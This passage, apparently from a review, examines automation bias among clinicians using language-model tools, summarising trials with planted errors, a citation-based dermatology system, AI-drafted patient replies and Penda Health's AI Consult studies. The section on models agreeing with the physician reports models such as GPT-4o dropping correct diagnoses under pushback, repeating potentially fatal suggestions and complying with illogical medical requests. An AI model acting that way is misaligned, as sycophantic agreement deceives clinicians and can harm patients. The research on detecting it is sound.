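Most of these mechanisms depend on the person and the workload rather than on the type of machine. After months of good answers from a chatbot, a physician has the same reason to check less that a pilot has with a reliable monitoring aid, and a busy clinic has just as many competing tasks as a cockpit. The mechanisms therefore probably apply to language models too, although only trials with the models can show how large the effect is.

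The prescribing experiment applies best to a background checker like Penda Health's, because in both the clinician writes the plan and the software checks it for mistakes. Challen and colleagues' point about normal results suggests that clinicians are most likely to stop looking when Penda's green check mark appears.

When a chatbot writes the plan, the clinician checks the software's work instead of the software checking the clinician's. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study had a list of drugs that included the dangerous one, so they could have found it by looking up every drug. A physician who reads a model's plan for a *Candida* infection can look up every item and still overlook the catheter, because the plan doesn't mention it.

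An alert system also has limits that someone can write down. If it checks for allergies, interactions and doses, then no alert means it found no problem of those three kinds. A hospital can tell its doctors that the system doesn't check kidney function, and they can learn to check it themselves. The hospital can also enter known errors into the system, count how many it catches and compare the result with a break-even figure like the one above.

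A language model has no fixed list of checks. It may mention kidney function in one answer and omit it from the next, so a physician can't learn which checks to do personally. A hospital can measure how often the model omits important steps across a set of test cases, but a physician can't use that average to identify what is missing from a particular plan. The plan will look complete even when a step is missing, because it will have a diagnosis, a drug, a dose and a follow-up date.

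One advantage of language models over alerts is that a physician who suspects a gap in the advice can ask about it. But automation bias makes physicians less likely to suspect one.

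## Whether physicians catch a language model's mistakes

A language model has no fixed list of checks, so physicians have to notice its mistakes one answer at a time. Recent studies suggest that they catch some but miss many, even after training in the use of AI. Researchers have studied this by planting errors in a model's advice and by recording how physicians respond to errors a model makes on its own.

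### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

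The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases, and another 22 to receive recommendations without planted errors. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against them, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing up to three next steps.

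Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For choosing the single best diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the two groups did about equally well on the other three, the adjusted loss averaged about 28 points on the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, the physicians who read the flawed advice lost about 40 points on each of those cases. Both assumptions could be wrong. For example, a physician who noticed an error in one case might have distrusted good advice in the next, which would have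 lowered scores on the cases with good advice too.

The control group had error-free advice, so the trial measures the effect of errors, not the net effect of having the tool. Part of the 14 points may be help that physicians with flawed advice missed, and part may be harm from being misled. Separating the two would have required a third group working without AI. There is other evidence that wrong advice can cause harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy below its unaided level.

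Every participant had the training, so the trial also can't show whether it helped. But 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from the model's mistakes, even though they were free to ignore the model and had more than 12 minutes per case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested whether a prompt to be careful would protect physicians better.

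### Advice that is wrong half the time

The 14-point figure is a poor estimate of how much physicians' overall performance would suffer in practice, because it reflects flawed advice in half of all cases, and no hospital would keep a tool with that error rate. If the advice were flawed in one case in 20 and each flawed case lowered the score by 28 points, the average loss would be only 1.4 points.

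The loss on each flawed case could be larger in practice, however, because people check a tool less when it has usually been right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

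When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These losses are larger than the 28 points estimated above, but the comparison is rough because rating an image differs from working through a written case and the radiologists saw every suggestion. Also, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, an error rate still far from that of ordinary practice.

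### What kind of errors the researchers planted

Qazi and colleagues' results are less useful here because they don't distinguish wrong statements from missing steps. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. It labels the flawed advice "Recommendations with Hallucinations", and the AEA RCT Registry entry refers to "deliberately flawed diagnostic information". Because a hallucination is something a model makes up, the planted errors were probably mostly wrong statements. But neither entry lists the errors, and the published abstract gives one combined result.

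The scores can't settle the question either, because a physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis will probably also leave out the test that would have revealed the right one, and lose points for both. In human-factors terms, accepting the diagnosis is an error of commission, but the patient may be harmed mainly because nobody ordered the test.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Retrieval-based systems give citations partly so that physicians can check the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use such a system. They built CORA, a dermatology system that searches medical texts, checks whether it has found enough evidence and, if not, searches again with a rewritten query. It then answers and displays the passages it used. In the physician study, CORA searched guidelines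 and a textbook, and its answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their original choice. CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight. None of these errors were planted, and participants were not warned that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

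Over the 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy improved for 37 of the 46 physicians and fell for one.

The adoption rate was 64.3%, meaning that physicians who were wrong switched to CORA's right answer in nearly two thirds of cases. The resistance rate was 64.6%, so physicians who were right kept their answer against CORA's wrong one about as often. Chanda and colleagues point out that physicians who simply deferred to the machine would have had a resistance rate near zero. But both rates depended heavily on what the physicians thought of the citations:

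| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Resisted CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when they saw no support for the model's wrong one, but they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. A physician who recognizes the topic may mistake the passage for proof. This resembles the "looking but not seeing" of the older experiments, since the physicians had just read and rated the passages.

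The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for resistance is 17.2% to 52.6% with perceived support and 79.2% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

It is less clear that the citations caused the difference, because the researchers did not randomly assign them. Physicians who were unsure about a question may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their answer. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have judged the passages more generously. To separate these explanations, Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, or no passages.

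Relying on the citations was also fairly sensible. In 219 decisions, the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. When the physician thought the citations supported CORA's answer, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions (84%), so switching was usually the better choice. When the physician saw no support, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 (67%), yet physicians adopted its answer in only 17 of those 50. By distrusting unsupported answers, physicians kept 23 right answers of their own but missed 33 corrections. Relying on citations worked well on average, but it misled physicians when CORA was wrong and its citations looked convincing.

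Physicians in ordinary practice could be more or less likely to resist a wrong answer than those in the study. The participants had to rate every passage, whereas a busy physician may never open a citation. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and a famous name might have made a wrong answer more persuasive. But a practicing physician could look elsewhere for contrary evidence, which the researchers asked participants not to do.

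Participants also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and laypeople deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders, but overall scores can hide a fall in resistance, as the CORA results show.

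### The arithmetic of reliance

Subtracting the errors that a model causes from those that it prevents gives the change in accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of all decisions in which only the model was right, and $b$ the share in which only the physician was. With $A$ and $R$ again as the adoption and resistance rates,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = a \times A - b \times (1 - R)$$

In the CORA study, $a$ was 171/736 and $b$ was 48/736, so

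$$\frac{171}{736} \times 0.643 - \frac{48}{736} \times (1 - 0.646) \approx 0.126$$

The formula gives a gain of 12.6 percentage points, while the observed gain was 11.8. The difference amounts to six answers, and the full counts reveal where they come from:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
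| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after CORA disagreed. They must have changed the other six after CORA agreed with them, although the formula assumes that nobody changes an answer after the model confirms it. Perhaps a cited passage raised a new doubt, or someone clicked the wrong option.

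Most of the physicians' gain seems to have come from CORA's answers or the passages it displayed, though Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that physicians might have improved simply because they had a second look at each question. In the 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA were wrong (the last row of counts), no physician found the right answer on the second look. Those questions were probably harder than average, which weakens this evidence. The study had no group that used conventional sources, so physicians might have done as well with a good textbook.

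By the same counts, a physician who copied every answer from CORA would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians did with its help. One who switched to CORA's answer only when it was right and their own was wrong would have scored 94.0%. The physicians missed 61 corrections by not adopting CORA's right answers and lost 17 right answers by adopting its wrong ones. Under-reliance was therefore the more common failure on these exam questions, as it was in Wu and colleagues' randomized study.

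### How accuracy can rise while severe errors increase

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well physicians resist bad advice. CORA was wrong and the physician right in only 6.5% of decisions, so the resistance rate has little effect on the average. If physicians had accepted every one of those wrong answers, the formula would still give a gain of 8.4 points. With a better model, such cases would be rarer, and a complete failure to resist would be even harder to detect from the average. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure.

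Accuracy also counts every wrong answer equally, so it can rise while severe errors become more common. For example, if five of the 110 wrong answers that were corrected in CORA would have caused severe harm, and eight of the 23 spoiled answers would, total errors would fall by 87 but severe errors would rise by three. With these counts, severe errors increase if a spoiled answer is more than about 4.8 times as likely to be severe as a corrected one, because there were about 4.8 times as many corrections.

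Medical training emphasizes dangerous conditions, so the errors that physicians make alone may more often concern obscure facts. A model could correct many of those errors while occasionally overturning sound judgment about an emergency. The reverse could also happen, because physicians may miss rare but deadly diseases that a model easily identifies. Chanda and colleagues counted right and wrong answers without grading the harm each wrong answer might do, so we can't tell from their study which is more common.

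### Draft replies to patients

Clinicians also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and the physician's main role is then to review the text. More than 100 health systems already use AI this way, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The article describes a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, by researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. Twenty practicing primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-generated drafts, four of which contained significant errors.

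Two of the four errors were wrong statements: a misspelled drug name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third draft missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one physician caught and corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. They also mention confirmation bias, in which a physician assumes the draft agrees with what they already think.

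Missing an error in a reply to a patient matters more than missing the same error in a prescription, because no pharmacist or nurse reads the reply before the patient does. The parent of the child with ketoacidosis would have to recognize that the advice was wrong, even though they asked for it because they didn't know what to do.

The simulation had no group of physicians who wrote replies from scratch, so the 65% doesn't measure automation bias. Some physicians might have missed the blood clot without a draft. It seems less likely that many would have invented outdated vaccine advice or misspelled the same drug. The physicians also knew that no real patient would read their replies, which may have made them less careful.

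NYU Langone Health tried an AI tool on 100 general medicine admissions to draft summaries of the hospital stays, Becker's Hospital Review reports in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Residents edited the AI-written drafts less than the physician-written ones, but the senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. This suggests that a second reader can help when the first has trusted the draft.

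### Models that agree with the physician who asks

So far the model's advice has not depended on what the physician believed. In a chat, physicians often mention what they suspect before asking a question, and the model may then adopt that suspicion. GPT-4 adopted the wrong year for a trial when Schwartz and colleagues included it in their question. A wrong answer that matches the physician's belief is harder to catch because nothing in it conflicts with that belief.

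Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's input changes a model's recommendations, using 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 at various reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version analyzed a case first alone and then after reading a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, with an instruction to do its own analysis. The list contained the correct diagnosis in one condition, while in another it omitted it and included plausible but harmful next steps.

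After reading the incomplete list, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to mention the correct diagnosis anywhere in their own lists. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning. This is direct evidence that a physician who shares an incomplete list when asking for a second opinion can make the model more likely to miss the same diagnosis.

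The models also repeated suggestions that expert clinicians had rated as harmful. Across 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. A physician who proposed such a step and then saw it in the model's plan could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

Good input from clinicians improved the models' answers much more than bad input worsened them. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models were 20.4 points more likely to include it. A model could achieve this gain by copying the list, so it doesn't show that the model reasoned better.

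Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with each model. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time the clinician argued for it, but it also switched from the right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time when the clinician argued for that. A physician therefore learns almost nothing about who is right by persuading GPT-4o to agree.

GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 26.3% of runs and abandoned a right diagnosis in 6.2%. It usually kept its diagnosis when challenged, but its agreement was more informative because it changed its diagnosis about four times as often in response to a correct argument as to an incorrect one. However, a physician who was right would usually have failed to convince it, and might have doubted their own judgment as a result.

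Clinicians were sometimes less persuasive when they gave reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 73.9% of runs when the clinician merely asserted a wrong one, and in 42.9% when the clinician gave reasons for it. One possible explanation is that the model evaluates an argument but treats a bare assertion as expert authority, though Lopez and colleagues say their experiments don't identify the cause.

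These were simulations with prepared text, and real conversations may be less one-sided. But when the researchers repeated the first comparison with data from the clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial, the models' answers again moved towards the clinician's. The proportion of runs in which the model and the clinician shared at least three next steps rose from 12.6% to 75.2%.

Other researchers have found models accepting false premises in simpler questions. *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* (Mass General Brigham) describes a study in which GPT-4 and similar models consistently complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to object. Medical Economics (2025) reports on a study in which chatbots elaborated on invented medical details that researchers had slipped into their questions.

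A model that goes along with a physician's mistakes gives the physician fewer chances to correct them. CORA answered without knowing what the physician had chosen, so it could be right when the physician was wrong. If it had seen the physician's answer first and agreed with a quarter of the mistakes it would otherwise have corrected, about 43 of the 171 useful disagreements would have disappeared. At the same adoption rate, physicians would have made about 27 fewer corrections. The resistance rate would not have been worse, because it covers only cases in which the physician was right. Researchers who measure only how physicians respond to disagreement would miss these lost corrections.

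### Little evidence on missed omissions

Almost none of this research separates omissions that physicians miss from wrong advice that they accept. Qazi and colleagues combined all the errors they planted into one score. The CORA study could hardly have tested omissions, because the right answer was always among the options on the screen. A physician who asks a model an open question about a bloodstream infection has no such list, and may never think of the catheter if the model doesn't mention it.

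Lopez and colleagues separated missing diagnoses from harmful suggestions, but only in the models' answers, not in what physicians did with them. The remaining evidence is the draft-reply simulation, which had two wrong statements and two missed warnings. Five of the 20 physicians flagged the missed ketoacidosis, and no more than seven caught any one of the other errors. These results give no sign that physicians caught wrong statements much more easily than missed warnings. But with only four drafts, the result could depend on the details of each one. A misspelled drug name, for example, is easy to overlook even without automation bias. The ketoacidosis draft is also hard to classify, because it gave the wrong explanation and left out the urgent one.

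Comparing raw counts of the errors physicians miss could be misleading. In Lyell and colleagues' alert experiment, errors of omission were more common than errors of commission when the software was wrong, but students also missed many dangerous drugs when they had no alerts at all. Compared with that baseline, false alerts changed the students' behavior about twice as much as missing alerts did.

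A clearer test would use two faulty versions of a sound treatment plan, one with a needed step deleted and one with a harmful step added. Specialists would first confirm that the two faults are equally dangerous. Physicians would then review one version or the other, while another group treated the same patient without a plan. The test would need many more reviews than the draft-reply simulation, which had 40 for each kind of error. If physicians missed 60% of the harmful additions and 75% of the deletions, researchers would need roughly 150 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each physician reviewed several plans.

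## Whether assistance prevents more errors than it causes

A physician who misses some of a model's mistakes may still make fewer errors with the model than without it. Testing this requires a comparison group that works without the model, which Qazi and colleagues' trial and the draft-reply simulation lacked. Wu and colleagues made that comparison with written cases, and other researchers have made it in working clinics in Kenya and Nigeria.

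### Written cases, with and without GPT-5.4

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues had 101 attending physicians (who have finished their training) write management plans for NOHARM cases. Nearly all practiced internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote six plans, for a total of 606. For two cases, they could search the internet and consult reference works, but not use AI. For another two, they had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then the highest-scoring model under similar instructions. For the last two, they could use anything, including commercial clinical AI products. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians can't explain differences between the conditions.

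On average, physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. Wu and colleagues call the gains "modest", and leading models alone scored higher than physicians with AI.

Many physicians made little use of AI. They messaged GPT-5.4 in 222 of the 404 cases where AI was allowed, though they used a different product in some of the others. Only 72 of the 101 physicians ever messaged GPT-5.4. Plans written with AI outscored plans written without it by a wider margin than random assignment to AI access produced. But physicians chose whether to use AI, so part of that margin may come from differences in the physicians and cases. Sending more messages was not associated with a better score.

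In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 recommended many appropriate actions that the physicians then left out of their plans. These omissions reflect under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias. For example, a physician might read seven good suggestions and write down only the four that answered the original question.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how each physician would have scored if they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plan. The combined plans scored higher than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's answers, so the physicians must have contributed appropriate actions that the model had missed. The combined plans also included any bad suggestions from the model, so the good suggestions evidently raised scores more than the bad ones lowered them.

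This doesn't mean physicians should copy every suggestion. The benchmark doesn't account for expense or staff time, and a patient may not be able to follow a very long plan. Some of the omissions may also have been deliberate. The result does show that a physician who adds to the AI's answer can do better than the AI alone, contrary to Emanuel and colleagues' prediction. However, few of these physicians seem to have used the AI that way.

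The analysis of disagreements covered only appropriate actions that either the physician or the model had left out. It did not count harmful suggestions that physicians copied from GPT-5.4. Copying one would lower a physician's score, so the average gain already reflects these errors, but their number is unknown.

Wu and colleagues cite two earlier randomized trials by Goh and colleagues among the evidence that models can outscore physicians on written cases. In the later trial, from 2025, Goh and colleagues gave five cases to 92 attending physicians and residents, half of whom were randomly assigned to have GPT-4 as well as ordinary sources. Wu and colleagues tested a much newer model and took their cases from real consultations, but they too graded plans for patients whom nobody treated.

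### Fewer errors in Penda Health's records

In Penda Health's study of AI Consult, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 real visits handled by 106 clinicians at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Most primary care in Kenya comes from clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. According to a later conference abstract by Korom and colleagues, clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool.

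Each time AI Consult runs, GPT-4o receives whatever the clinician has entered so far in the visit. Its instructions contain a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of problems that deserve a red, yellow or green response. In one example, missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, deserve a red alert. The model returns a color, a reason for it and an action to consider. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed.

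Independent physicians read records from both groups and rated the errors they found:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures also show roughly how common errors were. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits means a drop of about 7.2 percentage points. If that was 13% of the original rate, the original rate was

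$$\frac{1/13.9}{0.13} \approx 55\%$$

By the reviewers' standards, clinicians made a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool and in nearly half with it. Many of these errors were omissions. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians with the tool omitted history details, tests and follow-up plans significantly less often, and also made significantly fewer wrong diagnoses and inappropriate drug choices.

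In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated by clinicians with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's involvement is a reason for caution, since the company funded the study and employed seven of its authors, including the last author. The paper also reports larger reductions in errors when language models rated the records than when physicians did. For treatment errors, the reduction was 22% with GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, as the rater and 13% with physicians. The physicians' ratings are the better evidence because a model may give higher ratings to records that clinicians have revised on a similar model's advice.

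### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second test of AI Consult, this time with a patient outcome as the main measure. Most of the investigators were from outside Penda, but three worked there, and two of those three held stock options in it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

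The investigators randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned each patient 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family physicians then decided which patients had experienced "treatment failure", meaning they came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Neither the research assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

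Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group, whose officers had the tool, and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups' patients came from the clinics in different proportions. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585.

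In absolute terms, the result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large change in either direction is therefore unlikely.

The trial is compatible with the earlier finding of fewer errors. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If failures instead fell by 13%, as treatment errors did, the rate would drop from 2% to about 1.74%. Detecting that reliably would take about 130,000 patients, with the same allowance for similarities among one officer's patients. Reviewers found errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed in only one visit in 50. Most of these errors evidently don't cause treatment to fail within two weeks, since many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does.

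The panel also graded the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, their treatment plans and the completeness of their notes. Measures that depend less on how well an officer writes differed little between the groups. Officers with the tool made the correct decision about antibiotics for 42% of feverish patients, compared with 46% for officers without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were also no more likely to diagnose or treat high blood pressure. The software let officers copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement in ratings may reflect better writing rather than better care.

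Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents that the model cost. Cheaper drugs or slightly fewer prescriptions could explain the drop.

### Counting the errors that the tool adds

Comparing total errors between clinicians with and without a tool is the right way to find its net effect. The total even includes errors caused by clinicians thinking less carefully when they know a checker is running. But if a tool prevents 200 errors and causes 60, the comparison shows only that 140 fewer occurred. Korom and colleagues' headline figures and the trial's count of treatment failures are both totals of this kind.

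To separate the errors a model prevents from those it causes, reviewers have to read the clinician's first note, the model's advice and the final note. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026) describes such a review of 1,469 visits at 16 Kenyan clinics between July and September 2024. The dates match the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves.

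Physicians on the review panel judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%). In 67 of these, the recommendation appeared in the final record. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first note was completely gone from the final one. By this count, the tool removed risks about 1.8 times as often as it added them. It would still have done more harm than good if the added risks were, on average, more than 1.8 times as serious as the removed ones, and the paper's abstract doesn't compare their severity.

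Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations into the record, even though they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. Agweyu and colleagues describe this as "asymmetric adoption" of harmful and beneficial advice. The comparison is imperfect, because many notes may have needed no change. A record also cannot show whether the clinician would have made the same mistake alone, or whether the patient received the harmful treatment.

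Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team scored the same version's advice in 100 randomly chosen cases and found none of it unsafe, though one case lacked enough detail to judge. If 7.8% of answers were really harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain no harmful ones only about three times in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two reviews. More likely, the two groups of reviewers had different ideas of what counts as harmful. A hospital could therefore get a reassuring or a worrying result from the same tool depending on who does the review.

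Agweyu and colleagues had the trial's expert panel examine 1,000 red alerts from the redesigned version. The panel rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases.

Most of that last figure reflects clinicians ignoring good advice. Only 82 of the alerts contained advice that the panel did not rate as safe, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses concerned safe advice. At most 195 of those involved following the advice fully. In live care, as in Wu and colleagues' written cases, clinicians left out or only partly carried out a great deal of advice that reviewers considered sound.

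But a review of red alerts can find only false alarms and ignored warnings. If AI Consult displayed a green check mark beside a dangerous plan and the clinician missed the danger, that would be an error of omission in the human-factors sense, but the visit would not be among the 1,000 reviewed. To count such errors, reviewers would need to sample visits that ended with a green mark. They would then have to compare the problems missed in those visits with those missed by officers who saw similar patients without the tool.

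### When another physician examines the same patient

All these reviewers worked mainly from what the clinician had written. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) also had a physician examine each patient. Their working paper, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, covers 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025 and has not been peer reviewed.

A community health worker with a three-year diploma first interviewed the patient and wrote a plan. A language model gave feedback, and the health worker revised the plan. A physician who had not seen either version then examined and treated the patient. Later the physician compared the two plans without being told which had come after the feedback. Patients could also have laboratory tests for malaria, anemia and urinary tract infection, so the researchers didn't have to rely entirely on opinion.

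Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the feedback. They said that it had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw little difference:

| Problem in the plan | Before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | No change |
| Missing medication | 38.3% | 2.5 points lower |
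| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | 2.2 points lower |
| Wrong or unnecessary diagnosis | 18.6% | Not significant |
| Wrong or unnecessary medication | 20.8% | Not significant |
| Wrong or unnecessary care instructions | 4.5% | Not significant |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | 2.2 higher |

The feedback slightly reduced two kinds of omission but led to more useless tests. It had no measurable effect on wrong treatments. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback did not significantly reduce that share. There was weak evidence that it prevented a few of the most harmful plans.

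The laboratory results were just as mixed. Health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unneeded tests for anemia and urinary infection. After the feedback, they tested 14.5% of eligible patients for anemia, up from 9.1%. Nearly all the extra tests went to patients without anemia, and the share of patients who had anemia but weren't tested for it barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.8%.

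Abaluck and colleagues partly explain why so many changes did so little good. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations, and they chose the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Suppose 150 recommendations would improve a set of plans and 150 would make them worse. A health worker who follows a third of each makes 50 improvements and 50 new mistakes. In terms of the earlier formula, the adoption rate was low, the resistance rate was imperfect, and the model had no large advantage over the clinician to make up for either.

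A departure from the physician's plan isn't always a mistake. The physicians missed as many cases of anemia as the health workers did. The physicians also disagreed with three academic physicians who reviewed the records of 59 of the patients. The academic reviewers found that the share of plans with errors fell by 15.8 percentage points after the feedback, whereas the physicians who had seen those patients found a drop of only 3.6 points, which was not significant.

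Most of that disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic reviewers, who had more training, may have been right about the long-term benefit. Or the on-site physicians may have known from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. Either way, reviewers who read only the record can judge AI advice much more favorably than someone who has met the patient. Korom and colleagues' reviewers also read only the record, so the reductions they found in Nairobi may be overstated.

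The Nigerian results don't apply directly to Penda. The tool was a prototype, and the health workers were trained to treat its feedback as possibly flawed and adopt only advice they agreed with. They said they would ordinarily have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, and they knew that the physician would treat the patient regardless of what they wrote. Because each health worker wrote a complete plan before seeing any feedback, the study can't show whether people think less carefully when an assistant is available from the start.

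### What a checker can't find in the note

A background checker has access only to the record, but it can still detect some omissions. A model can prompt the clinician for a temperature if the record describes a feverish child without giving one, or for allergies if the record lists amoxicillin and that field is blank. History-taking errors fell more than any other kind in Penda's first study, which suggests that such prompts work.

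The rest of the note makes these gaps visible. A missing fact is much harder to detect when nothing in the note suggests it. Suppose a woman with a headache mentions as she is leaving that she fainted the day before, and the clinical officer doesn't write it down. The note describes an ordinary headache, the treatment fits the note, and AI Consult displays a green check mark. Similarly, a checker could connect a *Candida* infection with a central venous catheter if a nurse had recorded the catheter where the software could read it. Otherwise, it could only prompt the clinician to check whether the patient has one.

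Even some gaps that the model can detect don't interrupt the clinician, because Penda relaxed its rule for red alerts about incomplete histories.

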